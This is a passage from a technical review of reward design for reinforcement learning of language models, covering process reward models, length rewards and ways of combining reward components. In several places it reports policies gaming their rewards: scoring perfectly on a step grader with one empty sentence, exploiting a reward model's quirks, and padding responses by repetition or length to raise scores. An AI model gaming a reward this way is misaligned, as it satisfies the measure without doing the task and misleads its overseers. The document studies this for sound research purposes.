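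The experiment shows that a rising step score can be very misleading. It does not show that an outcome reward would have done better, because the problems are very hard for such a small model and there was no answer-only run. Tests on fixed solutions would not have revealed the problem with wording, since rephrasing the solutions changed their scores very little. Those tests did reveal another problem, which is that removing the question lowered the scores from Qwen's PRM by only 0.07 on average. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also warns that policies can exploit these models by writing longer responses.

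PROGRS tries to keep the useful part of such scores. In one example, the policy had to find the largest value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The answer is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81, but the policy assumed that all four numbers were equal and arrived at 0.75. Its steps were orderly and plausible, and the PRM gave them 0.736. PROGRS subtracts the average score of the wrong responses in the group, here 0.643, which leaves 0.093. Correct responses keep their full score. The result, multiplied by a weight, is added to the usual advantage. Wrong responses thus receive no bonus on average, but the policy can still learn which of them were better.

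Without the subtraction, accuracy on MATH-500 was 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% from rewarding answers alone. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every response, but they subtract it only from wrong ones, which also pushes the policy away from wrong answers. One of their experiments suggests that this push explains the benefit. With four responses per question, subtracting the group's average from all responses gave 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

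The gains were less consistent on other tests. On AIME 2025, PROGRS scored 10.7% and the answer-only run scored 12.3%. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS did best on MATH-500, but an answer-only run scored higher on the AMC competition, 66% to 57%.

VeriGate gives the PRM less influence. It uses the ordinary outcome reward when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and step scores only when every answer is wrong. This happened on 45.6% of MATH questions with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and on 39.9% after one pass through the training data.

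The paper reports average improvements of about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger one. These are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, and the absolute gains average only 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. On AIME, the larger policy went from 6.7% to 10%, which is one more problem out of 30 but counts as a 50% gain. With the smaller policy, the best answer-only method was Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO, which drops the two divisions discussed earlier. It reached 26.6%, about 1.2 points less than the paper's method.

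Most of that benefit came from using the PRM only in groups where every answer was wrong. When the product of the step scores was the whole reward in all groups, the smaller policy fell to 10.0%. Using that product only in all-wrong groups gave 26.7%, close to the full method's 27.8%. Training on step scores alone did less damage to the larger policy, which lost only about a point.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if every summed score in a group rises by the same amount. But a style that raises every *step* score equally can still favor longer responses, because VeriGate sums each step's score with those of all later steps. If each step score rises by 0.1, a ten-step response gains 1.0 at its first step and a five-step response gains 0.5.

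A practical way to check whether a policy has learned the peculiarities of the PRM used in training is to score its responses with a second PRM. A large gap between the two scores suggests that it has. After training on the product of step scores, the policy's responses averaged 0.51 from the training PRM and 0.03 from a different PRM, Math-Shepherd. With VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14.

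### What theory predicts

Step labels seem to contain more information than a final result, so one might expect learning without them to take far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions it does not. Suppose a learner has $N$ stored responses of $H$ steps, each with only a total score. It can search for a rule that scores individual steps so that they add up to the totals as closely as possible. When the learner uses this rule to predict the average reward of a new policy, the error is at most about

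$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rules and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ describes how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach a given situation and take a given step there.

$C$ concerns single steps rather than whole responses. Suppose a response has 20 steps with two options each, and the old policy chooses at random while the new one always takes the first option. If situations are distinguished only by step number, the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the first option at any given step, so $C$ is 2. But it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole sequence of first options, and earlier theory suggested that learning from totals would depend on this larger number.

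Language models do not fit this picture well, because a situation is the entire text so far and two different texts never become the same text again. At the last step, the situation contains the whole response, so $C$ is also about a million. The theorem still holds, but it is then of little practical use, and the usual guarantees for step labels have the same problem.

The theorem also requires that the total be a sum of step scores and that one of the candidate rules be exactly right. The "no harder" result also holds only up to factors that grow with the number of steps. Going from 5 steps to 20 multiplies the data needed for a given error in this bound by 64. The theorem concerns what a good method could learn from stored data, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap comes from the algorithms, which is compatible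 with the gains in the training comparisons.

Their second result is more directly useful. If a developer estimates the chance of success after each step, the change in that chance is a sound step reward, but using the chance itself may not be sound. If the reward were the chance itself, a step that lowers it from 90% to 80% would earn more than one that raises it from 30% to 60%. The last column of the pens table uses the change. As with the potential-based bonuses discussed earlier, the intermediate estimates cancel when the changes are added over a whole response.

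*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that step rewards and total rewards are almost equivalent when the data coverage is good. It also constructs a family of tasks that a learner can solve efficiently with step rewards, but that require exponentially many attempts in $d$, the number of dimensions in the problem, when the learner sees only the total. These tasks are as hard as a known search problem in which almost every choice earns nothing, much like a question on which every group of sampled answers is all wrong.

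*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome rewards favour shortcuts, such as recalling a familiar answer, and that step rewards rule these out. The proof assumes that a shortcut cannot produce steps that pass the check. This assumption can easily fail when the checker is a process reward model (PRM), as shown by the policy that earned a perfect score with one empty sentence.

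### When step rewards are worth their cost

Step rewards could help most when a policy rarely finds a correct answer, but PRMs are least reliable in that case. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores distinguished correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets. On questions that the policy still failed after one pass of ordinary training, accuracy stayed near zero whether they trained it with answer rewards alone, step scores alone or VeriGate. Over the full training set, VeriGate more quickly reduced the share of groups in which every answer was wrong, so it seems to help mainly with questions slightly too hard for the policy.

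An alternative to scoring intermediate steps is to sample more responses. In the PROGRS experiments, going from 8 to 16 responses raised answer-only accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.3 points, while adding step scores raised it by 6.5. This favours step scores, but the comparison does not fully count the compute used to run the PRM, which had 7 billion parameters to the policy's 1.5 billion. The same PRM would add relatively little compute to the training of a much larger policy, but it might also score that policy's reasoning less accurately.

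The case for rewarding intermediate steps is stronger when reliable reference steps already exist, as with worked solutions or a curated medical database, because the step scores are then easy to compute and harder to game. It is also stronger when a false step does harm even if the final answer is right. For mathematics problems that a policy sometimes solves, checking the answer remains the sensible default, and a process reward model (PRM) is worth trying mainly as a fallback when every sampled answer in a group is wrong. All the comparisons with answer-only training used policies of eight billion parameters or fewer, so they do little to challenge DeepSeek's decision to drop PRMs from large-scale training.

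## Whether the length of reasoning should be rewarded or penalised

Scoring reasoning steps takes reference solutions or a second model, but a program can measure length by counting tokens. Developers use length rewards to raise accuracy, either by encouraging longer reasoning or by discouraging needlessly long responses. They also use them to reduce the compute each response takes while keeping accuracy acceptable, which a length reward can do without raising accuracy.

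### Why length changes without a length reward

A policy trained only on correctness will write more if its longer responses are more often right. But GRPO's averaging also affects length. Leaving out clipping, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the group size, $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by that token's probability at sampling time. The division by $\ell_i$ causes the lenient treatment of long wrong answers described earlier. It also favours short correct ones. With an advantage of +1.73, each token's share is +0.0035 in a correct response of 500 tokens and +0.0009 in one of 2,000.

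According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the net effect is to shorten responses when the policy's accuracy is high and lengthen them when it is low. The paper considers the effect small in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses contribute about equally. It is stronger in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens. Correct responses come to dominate the update in GSPO, so responses tend to shrink.

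Liu, Chen and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the response length $\ell_i$. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026), which also gives all tokens equal weight. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses grew along with the reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, so the averaging does not explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, however, responses kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed.

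Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, and that division may sometimes be the main cause of the growth in length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Responses lengthened faster when GRPO divided by the standard deviation. The same growth appeared when training used only wrong answers, but not when it used only correct ones. The reward at first rose at the same pace in every run, so the extra length was not yet improving it. A plausible reason for the growth is that penalising a wrong answer also makes the token that ended it less likely.

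*What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy does not improve. This is a sensible first step because it adds no new reward component to tune.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on long chains of thought and then rewarded only correct answers. Responses grew until many exceeded the limit of 14,336 tokens, and accuracy fell. The share of responses over the limit levelled off below 100% because unfinished responses received no reward, so a token limit acts as a length penalty. The training library, OpenRLHF, is one of five projects in which Liu, Chen and colleagues found PPO code that divides by response length, and this averaging may have contributed to the growth.

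### Five length rewards

The simplest design is a cut-off. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, gave no reward to responses longer than 4,000 tokens. *DAPO* instead phases in a penalty over the last $B$ tokens before the limit $L$, so that the reward does not drop suddenly. For a response of $\ell$ tokens in that range, the penalty is

$$P(\ell) = \frac{(L-B)-\ell}{B}$$

and shorter responses lose nothing.

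Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward that deducts $\gamma$ for every token of a correct answer. Yeo and colleagues designed a cosine reward that favours short responses when the answer is correct and long ones when it is wrong, so that a policy that is failing on a question generates more reasoning. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, scale the penalty near the length limit by $s$, the share of responses in the group that are correct, so a long correct answer to a hard question loses little reward.

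| Design | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1 up to $L$ tokens, then 0 | 0 |
| Penalty near the limit | $1 + P(\ell)$ | $P(\ell)$ |
| Deduction per token | $1 - \gamma\ell$ | 0 |
| Cosine | $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos(\pi\ell/L))$ | $-5\,(1+\cos(\pi\ell/L))$ |
| Scaled by difficulty | $1 + s\,P(\ell)$ | $P(\ell)$ |

The next table compares responses of 2,000 and 12,000 tokens, with $\gamma$ = 0.00005 as an illustration. The cosine row uses Yeo and colleagues' main settings. The reward for a correct response falls from 2 to 1 as its length approaches the limit, while the reward for a wrong response rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit receives −10.

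| Response | Cut-off at 4,000 | *DAPO*'s limits | Deduction per token | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.95 |
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.06 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9.53 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |

*DAPO* penalises length only beyond 16,384 tokens. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway between that point and the limit, earns 0.5. If we scaled the penalty by difficulty, the same response would earn 0.94 when one response in eight is correct and 0.5 when all eight are.

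The cosine reward rises with length for wrong answers far more than it falls with length for correct ones. Lengthening a response from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.89 if the answer is correct and raises it by 8.89 if the answer is wrong. Padding that leaves the chance of success unchanged therefore raises the average reward unless the policy's accuracy is above about 91%.

Consistent with this, after enough training the policy lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively", a sign of trying another approach, less often. Penalising repeated sequences shortened the responses and improved test results. The same incentive may have gradually lengthened the responses of *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model trained with a cosine reward, although the paper attributes the increase to more thorough reasoning.

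Yeo and colleagues also tried a reward that increased with response length for correct answers, as Pradipta's length term did. Responses rapidly became much longer, and test performance fell because the model often reached the length limit before finishing.

### Does a length reward raise accuracy?

Testing whether a length reward helps requires a comparison run with the same training but no length reward. In such a comparison by Yeo and colleagues, a cosine length reward did better on several tests than rewarding correctness alone. But the run without the length reward was failing because its responses had exceeded the length limit, so the length reward helped by preventing that failure. In *JustRL*, where training was stable, adding *DAPO*'s length penalty lowered accuracy.

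Peng and colleagues compared several designs on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and average tokens per response.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0%, 6,612 tokens | 72.5%, 4,522 tokens |
| No length reward | 68.1%, 6,061 tokens | 72.5%, 4,182 tokens |
| Deduction per token | 64.6%, 4,747 tokens | 68.3%, 2,981 tokens |
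| Cut-off at about 4,000 tokens | 66.7%, 4,590 tokens | 72.1%, 3,824 tokens |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 68.5%, 4,908 tokens | 72.2%, 3,095 tokens |

The per-token deduction lowered accuracy by about four points on both models compared with training without a length reward. Peng and colleagues' own method barely changed accuracy and cut token use by 19% and 26%.

They give two reasons why the simple deduction fails. One is that wrong answers distort the comparison between correct ones. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, with an average length of $\bar{\ell}$, the gap between a correct response's reward and the group's mean is

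$$\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar{\ell}\right)$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The formula compares their lengths with 1,250 tokens instead of their average of 5,000, so both are treated as too long. With $\gamma$ = 0.00005, their rewards are 0.61 and 0.51 above the mean reward of the eight responses, compared with 0.75 without the length deduction.

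But standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the deduction has also lowered, from 0.433 to 0.326. The advantages become +1.88 and +1.57, which still average +1.73. The distortion therefore nearly cancels in this example, and matters mainly in versions of GRPO that skip the division.

Their other reason is that a fixed deduction is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones. The results only partly support this. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, accuracy fell most on the easiest test, GSM8K, from 81.2% to 76.1%, as average length dropped from 1,683 tokens to 421. On the much harder AIME 2025, accuracy was 23.3% with the deduction, 21.9% before training and 25.0% after training without a length reward. A likelier cause of the loss on easy questions is that the responses in a group are often all correct, so the update depends only on length, and dividing by the standard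 deviation magnifies small differences.

Peng and colleagues' method compares lengths only among correct responses and multiplies the resulting pressure on length by the share of responses that are correct, so the pressure is weaker on hard questions.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) trained copies of a model that predicts a shopper's next search, using different rewards. A length reward seemed to raise quality. A gated reward applies length pressure only to predictions that pass a quality threshold, and only above a token budget.

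| Reward | Prediction quality | Outputs with explicit reasoning | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.5% | 92.0% | 52 tokens |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 tokens |
| Ungated length penalty | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 tokens |
| Gated, fixed budget | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 tokens |
| Gated, budget set for each input | 75.2% | 97.0% | 24 tokens |
| Full gated design | 78.6% | 98.5% | 14 tokens |

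The ungated penalty looked successful at first, with quality at 72.8% and a median of six reasoning tokens. As training continued, the share of outputs with explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped below its starting level.

The full gated design multiplies quality by a factor that shrinks as reasoning exceeds the budget, and it prevents short, poor predictions from outscoring clearly better ones. It scored 5.4 points higher than rewarding quality alone. That is a large lead, but the frozen model judge that supplied part of the reward also helped score the results. The first gated version introduced the quality threshold and the budget together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gating.

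### Does it make responses cheaper at acceptable accuracy?

The evidence here is much stronger. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response shrank by 77%, from 10,499 to 2,466 tokens, while its average accuracy rose from 51.7% to 56.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 69%, and its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's average time per response fell from 59 to 12 seconds.

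They blame earlier losses of accuracy on the optimisation instead of the penalty. With plain GRPO, the cut-off steadily lowered the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024. They identified three problems and made a change for each:

- The cut-off made rewards noisier, so they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. This gained about three points at a similar length.
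- Clipping held back unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, so they raised the upper clipping limit.
- Early in training, nearly half of the questions had no rewarded response, mainly because all 16 responses were too long. Later, nearly 40% had only rewarded ones. The team used *DAPO*'s filter to drop both kinds of question.

With all three changes, responses first shrank and then grew back towards the limit as the policy learned to use its budget. Combining the same recipe with other length rewards, including a cosine one, gave different balances between accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than the cut-off. The cut-off also needed the least compute to train with, since generation can stop at the limit.

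These results show that optimisation matters a great deal, but the penalty may still reduce accuracy. When the team applied a cut-off of 6,000 tokens to a stronger eight-billion-parameter model, average response length fell by more than half, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspect that the public training questions were too easy for this model. To recover the lost accuracy, they took only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled them to 70%, and added them to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7%, and responses were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

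The *DLER* experiments also lack a run with the full recipe and no length limit, so they cannot show that the cut-off raised accuracy. In *JustRL*, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 55% on AIME 2024 with a limit four times as long, compared with 34.4% in *DLER*. The *JustRL* run was also much longer than the 450 steps for which Liu, Dong and colleagues trained their larger model, so the limit is not the only difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the *DLER* model could have reached higher accuracy with more tokens and more training.

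Pardinas and colleagues show how the form of the penalty can matter. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and three other kinds of task, once with a fixed penalty near the limit and once with the penalty scaled by difficulty.

| Test | Before | Fixed penalty | Scaled by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
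| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

On the hardest AIME problems, the model trained with the scaled penalty wrote longer responses than the one trained with the fixed penalty and was right 22% of the time, compared with 10%. It used about as many reasoning steps as the starting model but about 35% fewer tokens per step in correct responses. These figures don't show whether the compressed reasoning stays readable.

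AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the score with the scaled penalty had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across repeated tests. Both runs used a length penalty, so the experiment cannot show how accurate the model would have become without one. Pardinas and colleagues also trained with GSPO, whose averaging can shorten responses by itself.

### Why the results conflict

The length of the starting model's reasoning explains part of the disagreement. Models that imitate long chains of thought often write more than they need to, especially when they are failing. On AIME 2024, the larger *DLER* model's wrong responses shrank from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108. Shortening attempts that would have failed anyway saves tokens without lowering accuracy. The shopping model started with a median of only 52 reasoning tokens, so a strong ungated penalty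 soon removed its reasoning altogether.

The training budget matters too. Yeo and colleagues found that a context window of about 8,000 tokens worked better than 4,000 or 16,000 with the same number of training samples. They suggest that a policy needs more training to make use of a longer window. A limit that helps a short run could therefore hold back a long one, which may be why *DAPO*'s penalty hurt in *JustRL*'s long runs.

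The effect of extra length on reward depends on the task. In *How2Everything* (2026), Chang, Lo and colleagues trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with a language model judging whether each set contained a serious failure. Without a length reward, outputs grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the reference instructions, and scores rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text, though some of the extra detail may have been useful, since vague steps count as failures. When they added a reward for staying close to the reference length, the ratio stayed near 1.0 and scores still rose by more than ten points on all three models. The gains held up with two outside judges. This length reward applied to the instructions the user reads and was mainly meant to prevent reward hacking.

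Gating prevents a short, poor response from beating a longer, good one. If the penalty is 0.002 per token, a prediction with a quality of 0.6 and no reasoning beats one with a quality of 0.7 and 62 reasoning tokens, which scores 0.576. With a quality threshold above 0.6, the first prediction would gain nothing from being short.

A length penalty can reduce accuracy even when it applies only to correct answers. Peng and colleagues' penalty was of this kind, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by five points. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time with 1,600 tokens and 85% of the time with 400. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus 0.0001 per token, and a wrong answer receives 0, the average reward is 0.798 for the long responses and 0.816 for the short ones, so training favours the less accurate policy. The designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for each token saved.

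## How several reward components should be combined

A designer usually expresses such a decision as a weight. The standard composite reward for response $i$ is a weighted sum of its scores on $K$ components,

$$r_i = w_1 r_{i,1} + \dots + w_K r_{i,K}$$

and GRPO normalises this total within each group. When a composite reward gives poor results, one of its components may reward the wrong thing. Alternatively, the arithmetic may give the components a different influence from the one the designer chose. Experiments can separate these causes by keeping the components fixed and changing only how training combines them.

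*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a composite reward as hacked when any policy that earns the highest combined reward is worse, by the true standard, than some policy that earns less. This definition applies whether the fault lies in one component or in how the components are combined.

### How a small weight can have a full-sized effect

Suppose a policy answers a question six times and is wrong every time. All six answers get the same accuracy score and the same format score, but a length term with a weight of 0.1 makes the total reward 0.01 for three short answers and 0.09 for three long ones. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so GRPO gives the short answers an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. In a group with three right and three wrong answers that differed only in accuracy, the wrong answers would also get −1 and the right ones +1. Training therefore pushes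 the policy towards long wrong answers in the first group as hard as it pushes towards right answers in the second.

The weight has cancelled out. If the other components add the same amount $b$ to every response, and $c_i$ is the length score, then

$$A_i = \frac{(b + w c_i) - (b + w\bar{c})}{w\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}$$

Most software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. But with a constant of 0.0001, even a weight of 0.001 would give advantages of −0.8 and +0.8.

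The table compares three ways of calculating the advantages. The last column describes a group with three right and three wrong answers that differ only in accuracy, which has a weight of 0.8.

| Method | Short wrong answers | Long wrong answers | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1 | +1 | +1 and −1 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.4 and −0.4 |
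| Normalise each component, then apply the weights | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.8 and −0.8 |

The last row shows values before a final scaling across the batch. Both alternatives to GRPO give the length term roughly the influence its weight implies.

Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same cancellation in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained a small model without reference answers, rewarding each response with +1 if it agreed with the majority of the model's own answers and −1 if it disagreed. Agreeing responses also received a bonus or deduction of at most 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty varied along the text. When all responses in a group agreed, the bonus's weight of 0.1 approximately cancelled. Average accuracy on four benchmarks still rose by 2.08 points compared with training without the bonus, so magnifying a small component need not do harm if it favours useful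 responses.

The weights in the example resemble those in Pradipta's thesis, where three of five runs with a cosine length reward collapsed. If a policy is right 23% of the time on every question, about 21% of its groups of six contain only wrong answers. The magnified length term may therefore have contributed to the collapses, but this is an inference, because the thesis did not test another normalisation.

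*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the three methods as different treatments of the group's standard deviation. Only *DAPO* changes which groups contribute. If its filter checked correctness, it would discard the six wrong answers and solve the problem in the example. A filter that checked the total reward would keep them, since 0.01 and 0.09 differ. However, filtering by correctness lets the length term influence the policy only through groups with both correct and wrong answers.

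### Normalising each component separately

Adding the components before computing advantages can also hide how many goals a response met. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (The paper computes the variance by dividing by one less than the group size. Dividing by the group size gives −1 and +1.) Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, so a response that meets both goals gets no larger an advantage than one that meets a single goal.

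Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which NVIDIA released in January 2026, normalises each component within the group before adding them:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{i,k}$$

It then normalises the sums across all the responses in the batch:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

Without the batch step, the updates grow as the designer adds components, and some runs failed to converge. In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71 before the batch step, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41.

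The next table shows a group of four responses with equal weights. It uses the group size as the divisor in the variance and omits the batch step.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks A highest because A received the rarer reward. This helps if the goal that is met less often is also the more important one, but GDPO cannot determine whether it is.

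GDPO also recovers less information than the paper suggests. In a three-response example, the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1, so every total is 1. The paper says GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. With equal weights, however, the two sets of normalised scores are opposites, so they add up to zero for each response.

**Tool calling.** Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

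| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With the three-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 39.2% to 40.9%.

The score of 0% shows that leaving out the division is not always safe. A plausible reason is that correctness scores can differ by six points but format scores by only one. When the correctness scores in a group are tied, GRPO's division scales the differences in format score up to full size, and without it they stay small. If so, the same effect that rewards long wrong answers in the earlier example helped the policy learn the format here.

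The team trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. Its largest gain in accuracy over GRPO was on AIME 2024, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. GDPO's way of combining the rewards reduced the damage from the length reward but did not remove it. The smallest model had scored 29.8% on AIME before training, and neither method raised the AIME score of any of the three models.

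In the GRPO run with the smallest model, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate advantages. Magnified length differences in tied groups could be the specific cause, but this too is an inference. These runs used *DAPO*'s filter, though, which would have removed such groups if it checked correctness.

A seven-billion-parameter model learned to write programs with rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct solutions short. GDPO raised the average share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong responses on all four benchmarks.

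### Why lower weights fail and gates help

Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by giving the length reward a lower weight. With the seven-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the effect of the length limit. They explain that a policy tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever the weights.

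Suppose, for example, that a policy answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time with a long response and 5% of the time with a short one. On an easy question, it is correct 95% of the time with a long response and 93% with a short one. The table shows the average reward when every short response also earns the length reward and when only correct short responses earn it.

| Length reward | Hard, long | Hard, short | Easy, long | Easy, short |
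|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, for any short response | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.93 |
| Weight 0.25, for any short response | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Weight 1, only if correct | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.86 |
| Weight 0.25, only if correct | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

Even when the weight on brevity is cut to a quarter, the short response still has the higher expected reward on the hard question, although it is far less likely to be correct. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct gives the longer response the higher expected reward on that question and barely weakens the incentive to be brief on the easy one.

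This is gating. If component $k$ depends on component $l$ reaching a threshold $t$, the gated reward is

$$\tilde{r}_k = g\,r_k$$

where the gate $g$ is 1 when $r_l$ is at least $t$ and 0 when it is lower.

The team trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with both reward designs and both ways of combining them. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were over 4,000 tokens.

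| Method | Length reward without a gate | Length reward gated on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) |
| GDPO | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

This is the most direct evidence on whether the components or the arithmetic cause the problem. On AIME, changing only the arithmetic raised accuracy by 2.9 points, changing only the component raised it by 3.1, and changing both raised it by 7.5. But AIME is a small test, and the pattern was weaker on the other four benchmarks, where the gate lowered accuracy slightly on three with GRPO, and raised it on two and lowered it slightly on one with GDPO.

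Gating also made the weight easier to use. As the team lowered the gated reward's weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily, which it had not done without the gate. One drawback of gating is that more responses exceed the limit, as the table shows. Another is that a gated component gives no guidance when every answer is wrong. For example, a format reward meant to help a policy earn its first correct answers cannot do so if only correct answers receive it.

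Gates do not solve the problem of tied groups either. When every response in a group is correct, all pass the gate and length alone determines the advantages. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect in *CONCUR* for GDPO with eight responses and equal weights. If all eight are correct and one has a lower length reward, that response gets an advantage of −2.47 before the batch step, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. If four are correct and earn the full length reward, each of the four wrong responses gets only −1.87. A tiny difference in length can therefore count for more than a wrong answer. With a weight of 0.1 on the length reward, the figures would be −0.25 and −1.03, so a small weight limits the effect under GDPO.

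Whether gated reward components help can depend on the task. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of maths, code, instruction following and writing. Every task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Removing all the gated components raised the maths score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3.

The CONCUR method makes the smallest changes to the gated component's normalised scores needed to keep them from contradicting the main reward. By default, it also gives equal scores to all responses that earn the maximum main reward. On three models of four to eight billion parameters, it scored higher on average than seven existing methods and than training without the gated components.

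On maths questions with a right-or-wrong main reward, CONCUR stops the length reward from favouring a short correct answer over a long correct one. This protects accuracy, but it defeats the purpose of the length reward if the designer wants shorter answers. Peng and colleagues' length method instead compares lengths only among correct responses.

### Changing the weights during training

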